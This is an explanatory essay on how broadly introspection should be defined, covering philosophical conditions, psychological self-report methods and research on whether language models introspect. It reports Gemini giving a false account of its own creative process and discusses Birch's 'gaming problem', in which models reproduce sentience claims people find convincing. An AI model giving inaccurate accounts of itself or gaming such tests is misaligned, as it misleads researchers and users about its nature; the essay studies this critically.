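# Defining introspection for scientific study: how broad or narrow the concept should be

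## What introspection and self-report are, and what a scientific definition must do

Introspection is, roughly, the way people learn about their own present thoughts, feelings and experiences from within. Suppose a woman notices during a phone call that she is angry. People would ordinarily say that she had introspected. They would not say so if she had instead seen her flushed face and tight jaw in a mirror and concluded that she must be angry, even though she would have reached the same true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) draws the same contrast and adds that philosophers disagree about what else a process needs to count as introspection.

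Learning about your own state from a mirror might differ from simply noticing it in two ways. First, the mirror gives you only evidence that a bystander could also use. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of language models, illustrates this difference with hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to rely on your expression, your words or some physiological measurement. Second, using the mirror requires sight and an inference, while noticing seems to require neither. But the psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that noticing is also an inference, one so practised that it feels immediate, much as a strong chess player seems simply to see that a move is good. If she is right, the two cases differ less than they appear to, and the distinction between them needs another basis.

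Researchers now ask whether animals and AI systems introspect, and the answer depends on how broadly they define introspection at least as much as on the experiments.

### Five terms

A *self-representation* is any state of a system that carries information about that same system and that the system can use. The *target state* is the state that a self-representation is about, which in the example is the anger. Anger can last an hour before anything in the person registers it. During that hour, the anger could be a target, but the person has no self-representation of it. Some mental processes are never represented in this way. A standard example is the steps by which the brain picks out the sounds of speech, which nobody can find by looking inward.

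This notion of representation is weak enough that a phone's record of its own battery level satisfies it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, warn that one state is not about another just because the two vary together. Requiring that the system can use the information partly addresses this concern. The flush on the woman's cheeks varies with her anger, but she can't learn anything from it until she sees it. There is still dispute over whether usable information is enough or whether the system must also represent the state as a state.

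*Self-knowledge* is true and well-founded belief about one's own mind, however one came by it. The phone has a self-representation but no self-knowledge, because it has no beliefs. The woman at the mirror has self-knowledge without introspection. A person can also introspect without gaining self-knowledge, by attending carefully to their experience and getting it wrong. Several philosophers think most people make this mistake about vision. People tend to report a broad field of sharp detail, but on this view they experience clarity only in a small, quickly moving patch one or two degrees across.

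The meaning of *introspection* is disputed. As a starting point, it can mean whatever way of learning about one's own present or very recent mental states the woman uses when she notices her anger, but not when she infers it from her facial expression. Not every self-representation of a mental state comes about in this way. Even the deliberately broad definition that Kammerer and Frankish (2023) propose in *What forms could introspective systems take?* is meant to exclude a scientist who forms beliefs about their own mind by applying a theory to their own brain images.

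A *self-report* is a statement or signal that a system produces about itself, whatever process led to it. A person can have self-knowledge without reporting it, as when the woman knows that she is angry but keeps it to herself. Introspection can also occur without a report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, observes that people who can neither speak nor write presumably still introspect. Self-reports also don't have to use words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites work in which experimenters designed a task that let macaques signal whether they had the impression of seeing something, as distinct from whether they could detect it.

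A self-report can also describe a state that does not exist. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini, Google's language model, to write a short poem about elephants and then describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. This self-report had no target state and so no self-representation to express. Comșa and Shanahan attributed it to mimicry of the many human accounts of writing in the training data.

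A self-report can be accurate without being introspective. In Lindsey's example, a model describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the type of neural network such models run on). The description is true, but the model gives it because it learned that sentence in training, and it need not inspect its own architecture to do so.

### From method to object of study

In the late nineteenth century, introspection was the observation method of the new laboratory psychology, and its practitioners regarded it as a skill that required training. Wilhelm Wundt reportedly gave no credit to observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, and Edward Titchener wrote a training manual of some 1,600 pages. The method worked well for some questions, such as how small a difference between two sensations a person can notice. It failed to settle whether thought can occur without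 any sensory image, because each camp could offer only its own introspection as evidence and no third party could inspect it. Behaviourists, who wanted a psychology of stimulus and response, attacked the method from the 1910s, and the pure introspectionist programme collapsed in the 1920s. Cognitive psychology returned to studying inner processes in the 1950s but did not revive introspection as its method. Introspection became one faculty among many that experimenters might investigate. Distrust lingered, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, introspection became a respectable topic again only in the early 2000s, through research into consciousness and metacognition, which is cognition about one's own cognition. Experimenters in that tradition treat a person's report as data to be explained rather than taking it at face value.

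When psychologists used introspection as a method, they mainly needed instructions for carrying it out. To study it as a faculty, they need a definition that specifies which processes to study.

### Three jobs for a definition

A definition of introspection can try to match how people use the word, but people use it differently. In everyday English, someone who spends an evening asking why they left a partner last month, or whether they are as kind to their children as they suppose, is introspecting. Most philosophers of mind would say that neither is introspection, because the break-up was too long ago and kindness is a character trait, which they think nobody can introspect in the way one introspects a pain.

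Psychologists and philosophers can disagree about the same data because they define introspection differently, and more experiments of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers why they had chosen a particular pair of stockings. The position of the stockings had influenced the choice, but the shoppers denied this even when the experimenters suggested it. Psychologists tend to call this a failure of introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a philosopher can reply that the causes of a choice were never open to introspection, so the shoppers' error was a failure of something else.

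A definition can also mark out a field of research. Kammerer and Frankish define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. They want a starting point for comparing human, animal and artificial minds, and say they are not analysing either the everyday concept or the philosophers' one. Even if the word means something narrower, that is no objection to their definition, which should be judged by whether the things it covers are worth studying together. Stoljar thinks they are not, but allows in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection* that anyone may define the word liberally if doing so serves their purpose.

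A definition can also state what a test measures. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, counts a language model as showing "introspective awareness" when its description of an internal state is accurate, depends causally on that state, does so through a route inside the model, and draws on an internal representation of the state as a state. He limits this to what models put into words. He acknowledges that this limit would be wrong for introspection in general, since it would exclude people who cannot speak, but it is reasonable for an experiment if experimenters can check each requirement. Some requirements are easier to check than others, and Lindsey concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the last one.

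*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts Lindsey's four criteria. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, require only that a self-report be accurate and arise from the process it describes. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) treats introspection as a model's reasoning over its own policy, meaning its dispositions to respond to a given input. The claim that language models can introspect therefore means something different in each of these papers, and a model could meet one standard but not another.

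Quoting a result obtained under one kind of definition as if it had been obtained under another can mislead readers. This is a large part of what Singh and colleagues object to. They accept that the researchers they criticise defined their targets functionally, by what the model can do. But they argue that success on such a test does not support the stronger claim, suggested by phrases like "introspective awareness", that the model has a dedicated capacity for inspecting its own hidden states.

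### How a field-marking definition fails

A scientific definition can be too broad or too narrow. If zoologists defined a fish as any animal that lives in water, whales and jellyfish would count as fish. This definition would be too broad because its instances have so little in common that studying some is no guide to the others. Findings about the lungs of whales, for example, would not apply to jellyfish. If zoologists also required scales, the definition would be too narrow because it would exclude catfish, which are clearly fish.

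A definition of introspection can be too broad or too narrow. If any self-representation counted, a phone that records its battery level would be in the same class as a person noticing their anger, and it is hard to see what a researcher could learn about the person by studying the phone. Stoljar raises this kind of objection to Kammerer and Frankish's definition, even though it requires that a system represent its own mental states and be able to use those representations to control its behaviour.

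On the other side, a definition might require introspection to involve attending to a state of mind and detecting it directly. But someone asked whether they believe it will rain tomorrow will probably think about the weather rather than search themselves for a belief. Many philosophers count examples like this as introspection but doubt that they involve detecting an inner state. Kammerer and Frankish also worry that a definition modelled closely on human self-reflection may include features that only humans have, which would rule out introspection in animals and machines by stipulation, before anyone has studied them.

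A definition can be too broad and too narrow at the same time. For example, "introspection is making a true statement about oneself" includes a model that has learned to call itself a transformer, but excludes everyone who introspects in silence. Broadening or narrowing the whole definition would fix one fault and worsen the other, so it needs different constraints.

The freedom to stipulate a definition is also limited. A definition that marks out a field has to include the clear cases, and those come from ordinary usage. A definition that excluded noticing one's own anger might pick out an interesting topic, but there would be no reason to call that topic introspection. Philosophers have proposed about half a dozen conditions for sorting the remaining cases, and they agree on only some of these conditions.

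### How a language model produces text

Many of the recent test cases are language models, and judging them requires knowing which routes information can take through them.

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Leiden", which one method divides into "Lei" and "den". The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Each layer adjusts a token's numbers based on that token and the ones before it. The numbers at each layer are the model's *activations*. They are the closest thing the model has to temporary internal states, and most experiments on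 introspection in language models use some pattern in them as the target state.

After the last layer, the model turns the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token from that distribution, a step called *sampling*. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the software nearly always draws the most likely token, and at a high one it draws unlikely tokens more often. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) points out that the same input can therefore produce different outputs. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a chat window hides this loop by showing one finished reply, although the model ran separately for every token in it, using only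 its trained weights and the text so far.

An internal state can thus affect a later self-report in two ways. While the model processes a token, it can draw on the activations at earlier tokens, so the influence can stay inside the network. The state can also affect which words the model produces, and the model can then read those words as input and draw a conclusion from them. This second route resembles learning about yourself from a mirror, since anyone with the transcript could draw a conclusion the same way.

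Whether a model's report of its own temperature counts as introspection depends on the definition. Temperature adjusts the probabilities after the model's last layer, so the model has no direct access to its value and can detect its effects only in the text already sampled. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it answered correctly and cited the consistency of its recent responses as the reason. They regard such correct answers as a minimal form of introspection because a causal chain leads from the setting to the report. The same answer would not qualify under Lindsey's criteria, because the chain runs through the model's own output.

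## Six conditions that philosophers place on introspection

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel lists six conditions that a process might have to meet to count as introspective. In the 2024 revision, he writes that few philosophers of mind would call a process introspective if it failed the mentality, first-person or temporal proximity condition. Many of them also require directness, detection or effort, but they disagree about which, partly because they hold different theories of how people know their own minds.

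### The conditions nearly everyone accepts

The *mentality condition* is that introspection produces, or aims to produce, knowledge or judgments about mental states, events or processes, and not directly about anything outside the mind. The sense of where one's limbs are seems to be a borderline case. If you close your eyes and cross your arms, you know both that your arms are crossed and that they feel crossed. Only your judgment about the feeling meets the condition, because arms are not part of the mind. A judgment about a feeling can be right even when the corresponding judgment about the body is wrong. After a dental anaesthetic, for example, a patient's lip may feel swollen when it is its normal size.

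The *first-person condition* is that the process gives direct knowledge only of one's own mind. Noticing an itch meets this condition because, as the philosopher Alex Byrne points out in *Introspection and Evidence*, the method does not work on anyone else's itch. The woman who learns from a mirror that she is angry does not meet it, because she could read anyone's face in the same way. A few theorists have come close to saying that people know their own minds only by the methods they use on others. If that were true, nobody would introspect under this condition.

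The conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are harder to classify. Their bodies are otherwise separate, but a band of neural tissue links their thalami, which relay sensory signals. Langland-Hassan's *Introspective Misidentification* describes reports that Krista could say there was a toy pony in front of Tatiana while their mother covered Krista's eyes, and that Tatiana knew where someone was tickling Krista. Nobody had run a controlled study of these abilities when he wrote. If the reports are right, each twin seems to learn about her sister's experiences in a way that other people can learn only about their own.

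Langland-Hassan considers two explanations. Krista's brain might use signals from the link to build its own copy of Tatiana's experience. Krista would then be introspecting her own state and inferring from it what her sister saw, which is consistent with the first-person condition. Or there might be only one experience, in Tatiana's visual cortex, which Krista's introspective processes reach through the link. Then the condition holds only if the experience is also Krista's.

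One could argue that whatever a person introspects becomes part of that person's mind. Langland-Hassan calls this principle "Midas Touch" and rejects it. People have many mental states that they cannot introspect, such as repressed beliefs, so something other than introspection must make those states theirs. He therefore sees no good reason to think that introspecting a state is enough to make it one's own. So Krista might introspect an experience that belongs to Tatiana alone, though he claims only that this is possible. *A case of shared consciousness* (Cochrane 2021) argues that the twins most likely do share some experiences, because the brain processes content locally. *Shared consciousness and asymmetry* (2022) argues that even if they do, each twin would know her own mind in a way that she could not know her sister's.

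An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry called wired brains "marginal cases at best". Schwitzgebel now writes only that how to interpret them is disputable. The case of the twins does not refute the first-person condition, but anyone who uses that condition needs to explain what makes a mental state one's own.

The *temporal proximity condition* limits introspection to one's present mental life, or to a narrow window around the present. Suppose you thought about Montaigne during yesterday's walk. You may know this, but not by introspection alone. You can introspect that you now have a vivid memory of thinking about Montaigne, but this would be true even if you had actually been thinking about Pascal. Likewise, you can introspect your attitude to an election in November, but not how depressed you will feel if your candidate loses.

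Philosophers disagree about whether introspection should include states from the immediate past. If introspection works by detecting a state, detection probably takes a moment, and the state may have changed by the time the person makes a judgment about it. The nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte thought that nobody could observe their own reasoning as it happened, because the thinker would have to split in two, one part reasoning and the other watching. William James answered that the thinker could look back at the thought immediately afterwards. Limiting introspection to strictly present states would exclude James's method.

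### The disputed conditions

The *directness condition* is that introspection produces judgments relatively immediately. Gertler, in *Renewed Acquaintance*, asks readers to pinch themselves gently and attend to the sensation. They learn something about their experience straight away, which meets the condition. Schwitzgebel gives an example that fails the condition, in which someone sees a car twenty feet ahead and infers that they must be having a certain visual experience.

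He admits that directness is difficult to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), which Gertler and Matt Duncan revised in November 2026, separates two meanings. If you see wet pavement and realise that it rained last night, your awareness of the rain is indirect in both senses, because you rely on your awareness of the pavement and because a series of events lies between the rain and your awareness of it. Awareness can also be indirect in only the second sense. A mechanism in your brain might produce the judgment that you are in pain through several steps that you know nothing about. You would not be relying on evidence, even though a series of events connected the pain to the judgment.

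The *detection condition* requires introspection to pick up a mental state that already exists. The judgment must depend on the state causally but not ontologically, meaning that the state causes the judgment but the two are separate, like a fire and the alarm it sets off. Someone who puts down a book and notices a headache that began an hour ago meets the condition.

Schwitzgebel illustrates a failure of the detection condition with a sentence that makes itself true. He imagines silently telling himself that he is now silently saying a certain phrase, and he picks the phrase, "haecceities of applesauce", only when he gets to it. The sentence meets the mentality and temporal proximity conditions because it is about a current mental event. It meets the directness condition because he knows it is true without inferring it from anything, and the first-person condition because the event is his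 own and he could not know about someone else's inner speech in this way. But he has not detected anything, because there was no inner speech about applesauce until he produced it, and any other phrase would have made the sentence just as true. This is why many people would hesitate to call it introspection, even though it is perfectly accurate.

A slightly different case is declaring that you have a mental image of a pink elephant while deliberately forming one. The declaration does not guarantee its own truth, because you might fail to form the image. But if you succeed, you are reporting a state that you created in order to report it.

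The *effort condition* is that introspection requires some special act of reflection and does not run constantly and automatically. Pausing to work out whether one is bored or sad meets this condition. Continuous monitoring of one part of the brain by another does not, even if it meets every other condition.

However, "not constant" and "requires effort" are different requirements. The woman who notices during a phone call that she is angry does not do this all the time, but she may have made no effort to do it. The anger may have caught her attention while she was thinking about the call. Renero, in *Modes of Introspective Access*, calls this kind of introspection "stimuli-induced" because the mental state prompts it. Introspection is "self-triggered" when it begins with a person's own interest and choice. If the effort condition required a deliberate act, it would exclude her case, which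 is one of the clearest examples of introspection.

### Theories that break a condition

According to *inner sense* theories, introspection is like perception, but directed at the mind. David Armstrong described it as a "self-scanning process in the brain". Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple mechanism for it. Suppose you want your father to fly to Hong Kong on Sunday. The mechanism copies the content of the desire, puts "I desire that" in front of it and stores the result among your beliefs. The desire causes the new belief and remains separate from it, as the detection condition requires. The process is also direct in the sense that you do not have to reason from evidence.

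Inner sense theories can conflict with the effort condition. Armstrong thought the scanning was more or less continuous. He and William Lycan also connected it to consciousness. If conscious experience requires inner monitoring, the monitoring must continue as long as the person is conscious. Armstrong's theory also weakens the first-person condition. In his view, a person's scanner happens to be connected only to that person's own brain, but it could in principle be connected to someone else's, which would give a kind of telepathy.

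Sydney Shoemaker objected to the claim that a mental state is separate from the judgment about it. If they are separate, he argued, a rational person could have normal mental states and be unable to recognise any of them. Such a person might see herself taking aspirin without realising that she was in pain. Shoemaker thought this was impossible for a rational person with the concept of pain, and that being in pain must partly consist in believing that one is. Amy Kind replied that even if every rational creature can know its own mind, it might do so through inner sense. Shoemaker's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt the detection condition but does not refute it.

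*Acquaintance* theorists also think that the connection is closer than cause and effect, at least for some judgments about experience. According to Gertler, a judgment such as "I'm experiencing pain" can be tied directly to the pain that makes it true. *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (Chalmers 2003) explains how such a tie could arise. Someone looking at a red apple attends to the quality of the experience and forms a concept of that quality from the act of attention. The experience then partly determines what the resulting belief is about. If the person had experienced green and everything else had been the same, the belief would have had a different content.

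Acquaintance is direct in both of the senses above, but it conflicts with the detection condition because the experience is part of the belief. It differs from the applesauce sentence because a pain usually starts before anyone thinks about it, and thinking about it doesn't create it. Acquaintance is therefore compatible with the requirement that the state already exist, but not with the requirement that the state and the judgment be separate. A definition that kept only the first requirement would exclude the applesauce sentence and still admit acquaintance.

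*Transparency* theorists think that people often learn about their own minds by thinking about the outside world. Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts as if they had asked whether there will be one. Byrne (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, treats this as an inference from "there will be a third world war" to "I believe that there will be a third world war". The inference looks bad, because a future war is no evidence about anyone's present beliefs. Byrne replies that people infer only from premises they believe, so anyone who draws the inference believes the premise, and the conclusion is true even if the war never happens.

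An inference that starts from the outside world conflicts with at least the strong forms of the directness condition. Fred Dretske gave a similar account of perceptual experience. He held that you learn that you are having a certain experience by perceiving the object, much as you learn your weight by seeing the dial on a bathroom scale. This closely resembles the inference from the car, Schwitzgebel's example of what the directness condition excludes. Yet Dretske explicitly presented his account as a theory of introspection.

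Transparency can also conflict with the detection condition. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that considering a question may create a new belief instead of revealing an existing one. Someone who has never thought about a third world war might make up their mind on the spot. They can't avoid this by resolving to draw no new conclusions, because they would already need to know which conclusions they had drawn. The conflict is less clear if the person already had the belief, because Byrne's inference then starts from that belief and causally depends on it.

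Richard Moran makes this feature central to his theory. He thinks that when someone asks what we believe or intend, we normally consider the reasons and make up our minds, and so know the answer as our own commitment. *Introduction: self-knowledge in perspective* describes his argument about an imaginary power of "self-telepathy", which would let a person know their own states immediately, without inference. Moran thinks this person would still lack the authority to make up or change their mind. His theory is compatible with the directness condition but not the detection condition, because the person settles what they believe instead of discovering it.

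Victoria McGeer develops a more forward-looking kind of *self-shaping*, which few philosophers would call introspection. A person who publicly calls herself a committed vegetarian creates expectations, and living up to them helps make the description true. McGeer compares her to a driver, who can say where the car is going because she is steering it, while a passenger can only watch the road.

*Expressivists* compare "I'm in pain!" to a wince. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that adults teach a hurt child to use words in place of crying. Dorit Bar-On accepts that the words, unlike a cry, can be true or false, but thinks that they come straight from the pain, without a prior judgment that one is in pain. In such a case, the pain exists before the words, is separate from them and causes them, but the speaker has not detected it. So a statement can be true and caused by a separate, earlier state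 without meeting the detection condition. The definition that Comșa and Shanahan apply to language models requires only accuracy and causation, so a child's trained cry of "I'm in pain!" would seem to count as introspection under it.

### What requiring all six would exclude

A definition that required all six conditions would exclude continuous inner sense, which fails the effort condition. It would also exclude acquaintance, self-shaping and expressivist accounts, which fail the detection condition, and transparency accounts, which fail the directness or detection condition. A theory in which people deliberately attend to an existing experience and form a separate judgment about it would probably meet all six. Alvin Goldman's account is roughly of this kind. Christopher Hill also gives attention a central role, but he thinks that attending to an experience often intensifies it and can create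 it, so his account only partly meets the detection condition.

The definition would therefore settle which theory of introspection was correct before anyone looked at the evidence. Suppose experimenters found that people answer "Do you believe it will rain?" using only the processes by which they think about rain, and that the brain has no mechanism for monitoring beliefs. Under the six-condition definition, the experimenters would have to conclude that people never introspect their beliefs, though it would be more natural to say they had discovered how people do it. Renero makes a similar complaint about a narrower dispute, in which inner sense theorists build a causal connection into the definition of introspection and acquaintance theorists build in a direct one, so each side's definition rules out the other's theory.

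A defender of the strict definition can reply that some of these theories deny that introspection occurs, and should be described that way. The word comes from the Latin for "looking into", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inner observation is perhaps its most common meaning in writing on self-knowledge. Evans argued that people look outwards, so calling his procedure introspection hides what is original about it. Chemists who rejected phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to escape from burning things, said that it did not exist, rather than keeping the word as a name for whatever happens in a fire.

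This reply is convincing if "introspection" names a particular mechanism, as "phlogiston" did, but less so if it names something that several theories try to explain, as "burning" did. Chemists still talked about burning after they gave up phlogiston. Philosophers use "introspection" both ways. Tyler Burge and John Heil both hold that a thought about one's own thinking contains the thought it is about. Heil calls such self-knowledge introspective, while Burge seems not to.

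The reply also works better against some theories than others. McGeer's vegetarian is mainly making something true about herself, so we can easily say that she isn't introspecting. Byrne and Dretske try to explain how people find out about their beliefs and experiences, including in cases that nearly everyone would call introspection. If we say that Byrne and Dretske deny introspection, we also have to say that those cases might not be introspection.

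Dropping all three disputed conditions would make the definition too broad, since the applesauce sentence would then count as introspection. Schwitzgebel, who thinks that introspection draws on many processes, observes that most accounts offered as theories of introspection meet at least two of the three. But they do not all meet the same two, so anyone who wants a narrower definition, as Stoljar does, has to argue for each condition separately.

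## Self-report as evidence of introspection in people and AI systems

Researchers usually have to rely on what a person or language model says to judge whether a process counts as introspection, however they define it. A self-report can be the last step in a chain. For example, a woman is angry during a phone call (the target state), something in her registers the anger (the self-representation), and she says "I'm angry" (the self-report), which is the only step other people hear.

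Either link in the chain can fail. A report can also occur without the earlier steps, as when Gemini said that it had read its elephant poem aloud.

### Why the same report can have different sources

Suppose two people receive the same insulting phone call. Afterwards, one says she was furious and the other says he was slightly annoyed. Kammerer and Frankish distinguish three possible sources of this difference. She may have been angrier, in which case the difference arose before either of them introspected. They may have been equally angry, but his introspection registered less of it. Or their introspection may have worked identically, but they chose different words because he reserves "furious" for extreme anger. The reports would be the same in each case, so several incompatible theories of introspection can fit the same reports.

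Introspection may be inseparable from the choice of words. If someone works out what they feel partly by trying out words for it, their vocabulary affects the introspection as well as the report.

Kammerer and Frankish suggest giving people the same perceptual task and looking for those who perform equally well but describe their experience differently. Kammerer and two colleagues used this approach to study whether people think they see more at a glance than they can report. Equal performance makes it less likely that the difference in descriptions arose before introspection, but it is much weaker evidence against a difference in how people use words.

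### Asking people what they are thinking

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that psychologists should treat a verbal report like a reaction time, as behaviour that needs explaining. Their explanation depended on which memory store the report came from. In their model, short-term memory holds the few items a person is attending to, and the person can put these into words directly. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report the 315 they get from 7 times 45, because they have to keep it in mind to finish the sum. Someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves the answer in one step, so they have no intermediate result to report. People also can't report the intermediate steps of a well-practised skill in this way, because those steps no longer pass through short-term memory.

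A *concurrent* report describes what a person is attending to at that moment, as in thinking aloud. A *retrospective* report comes afterwards. If it comes immediately after a short task, some of the information may still be in short-term memory. If an experimenter waits until the end of a long session and asks "How did you do these tasks?", people may describe how they think one ought to do them. Ericsson and Simon attribute many inaccurate reports, including those that Nisbett and Wilson collected, to experimenters asking for information that people had never attended to and so had to infer.

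The strength of a self-report as evidence also depends on how the question is worded. If an experimenter asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a person can say yes without remembering anything. If the experimenter asks which subgoals the person used, "X" is better evidence, although the question still reveals what kind of answer the experimenter wants. The evidence is strongest when a person mentions X unprompted while describing how they solved the problem. All three people report using X, but each answer is harder than the last to explain without supposing that the person remembers using it.

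Thinking aloud might change the thinking it is supposed to reveal. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud had practically no effect on how well people did (a correlation of −0.03). When experimenters asked people to describe or explain their thoughts, people did better than they did in silence, so the request had changed the process under study. Both procedures tended to slow people down. These findings are reassuring about thinking aloud, but they don't show that the reports are accurate.

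*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that concurrent reports of decision making were more detailed than retrospective ones and revealed more about the steps people went through. But people can't think aloud all day, and most experience happens outside laboratories. *Descriptive Experience Sampling* describes a method that the psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed for everyday life. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random, and at each beep they immediately write down what they were experiencing. They record about six moments in a day, and an investigator interviews them about each one within 24 hours.

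This method avoids some of the problems that Ericsson and Simon identified, because people report on particular moments and take notes almost immediately. But the interview comes later, and the investigator helps produce the final description. There is also no independent record of whether, say, the person was talking to themselves when the beeper sounded.

### Scoring confidence against accuracy

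Confidence ratings are easier to check because the experimenter knows whether each judgment was right. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) cites a survey in which consciousness scientists ranked these ratings among their four preferred measures of conscious perception.

Suppose Ana and Ben each look at two faint patches of light, say which is brighter, and rate their confidence as high or low. They each do this 100 times. Each is right 70 times and reports high confidence 50 times.

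| | High confidence, right | High confidence, wrong | Low confidence, right | Low confidence, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 15 | 35 | 15 |

Ana is right 90% of the time when she is confident and 50% of the time when she is not, which is no better than guessing. Ben is right 70% of the time either way, so his confidence does not predict whether he is right.

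One way to score this is to pair every right answer with every wrong answer, which gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs for each person. A pair earns one point if the right answer got the higher confidence rating, half a point if the ratings were the same, and zero otherwise. The score is the total points divided by 2,100, so a perfect score is 1, and the expected score for someone who chose ratings by tossing a coin is 0.5. Ana earns 1,125 points from pairs in which the right answer got the higher rating and 425 from the 850 ties, so her score is 1,550 ÷ 2,100, or about 0.74. Ben's score is 0.5, the same as the expected coin-toss score.

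Ana and Ben are equally accurate and report high confidence equally often, so Ana's higher score does not come from better eyesight or from a difference in how readily she says "high". Her ratings carry more information about her errors than Ben's do about his.

The score doesn't explain why this is so. Perhaps Ana's trials were a mixture of very easy and very hard ones, while Ben's were all of medium difficulty and gave him less information to base his ratings on. Or perhaps Ben can feel the difference between knowing and guessing but presses the confidence buttons carelessly. Kammerer and Frankish cite evidence that differences between people's confidence ratings are stable across perceptual tasks, which makes it less likely that such differences in general are accidents of one set of trials.

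Even if Ana is better at telling when she is wrong, she might do it without introspecting. She may have learned that her slow answers are usually wrong, which an observer with a stopwatch could also learn. Or her ratings may be about how similar the patches look, not about her own state of mind. The same possibility complicates studies of uncertainty in animals.

### Learning to talk about feelings from text

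We can't check most self-reports, such as "I'm in pain", against a known correct answer. People usually have pains while they are learning to talk about them, which gives us some reason to think their words are connected to their feelings. A language model learns the same words from people's descriptions, and could learn to use them convincingly whether or not it had any feelings.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the *gaming problem*. His main concern is sentience, roughly the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure. A system games a test for sentience if it isn't sentient but shows behaviour that people treat as a sign of sentience, and shows it because they treat it that way. *Large Language Models and the Gaming Problem* compares this to greenwashing. When Birch managed a small charity's money, he found that some funds that were supposed to exclude the companies with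 the largest fossil fuel reserves still had multinational oil companies among their top holdings. Those companies had learned to meet the criteria without any real commitment to giving up fossil fuels.

Gaming does not require an intention to deceive. Researchers at Imperial College London built robotic patients that show pained expressions in response to pressure, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. A visitor who knew nothing about the project might think someone was torturing the robots. Once we know how the robots work, we can discount their expressions. Language models' descriptions of feelings are harder to discount because nobody programmed them directly. The models learned from an enormous amount of text which descriptions people find believable.

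Birch thinks this makes our evidence about language models worse than our evidence about fish, even though fish can't describe what they feel. A fish that shows signs of pain has no information about what people find convincing, so it can't be gaming the test. Chalmers makes a related point in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), and suggests that a model would provide somewhat stronger evidence if it described consciousness without having learned from text about it. Birch doubts that such a test would be practical for language models, because developers would have to withhold any collection of human writing too large to check, and the models would then lose the abilities that make them worth testing.

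Developers can reward a model during training for either claiming or denying sentience, so its denials are not automatically more trustworthy than its claims. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters roughly 50 questions about consciousness and experience, and the models consistently denied being sentient. The researchers also trained classifiers on the models' activations to check whether the models believed their own answers. This is a useful check for insincerity, but a model can sincerely believe something about itself that it learned from text rather than through introspection.

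The gaming problem is most serious for reports that a model could have copied or adapted from its training text. If a model correctly described something about its own processing that no text had mentioned, mimicry would be a much less plausible explanation.

### Training models to answer questions about themselves

In 2023, Perez and Long proposed a way to use this difference. They thought existing language models' self-reports were not evidence of internal states, but that training might improve the reports. Developers would train a model on many questions about itself with known answers, such as how accurately it can answer questions on some topic, whether it wrote a certain passage, and which part of a prompt most influenced its reply.

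A model could learn to answer these questions without introspecting. Perez and Long therefore suggested removing documents that reveal the answers, and limiting how much the model could write before answering so that it could not infer the answers from its own output. They would then test it on kinds of questions left out of training. If it did well, they would ask it about pain, desire and consciousness.

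They also proposed a control, in which developers would train a second version of the model on similar questions that were not about itself, such as questions about average accuracy on a maths exam instead of the model's own accuracy. If the first version was more likely to say that it felt pain, the difference might reflect what it had learned by introspecting. But it might only show that training a model to talk about itself makes it more willing to claim feelings, so the two sets of questions would have to be very closely matched.

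The hardest step is going from questions with known answers to questions without them. A model could learn to report its own accuracy by introspection and still answer questions about pain by imitating people. Perez and Long also acknowledge that the training could change the states they want to detect. On some theories, consciousness partly consists of representing one's own states, so teaching a model to introspect could make it conscious.

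Researchers have since tried several parts of this programme. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained models to report behaviours they had learned in earlier training. Because it used a more varied set of behaviours than previous work, the models' reports generalised much further beyond the training examples. The paper leaves open whether this is introspection in a strict sense, which would require access to facts the model could not have derived from its training data.

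In *Me, Myself, and π*, researchers trained a small model to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary words. They then asked it what its first word would be. The training included no questions of this kind, but the model's answers to them improved. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate each prompt with a word, and gave the same word when asked about its reply. If so, it could get the right answer without representing its own tendency to say that word.

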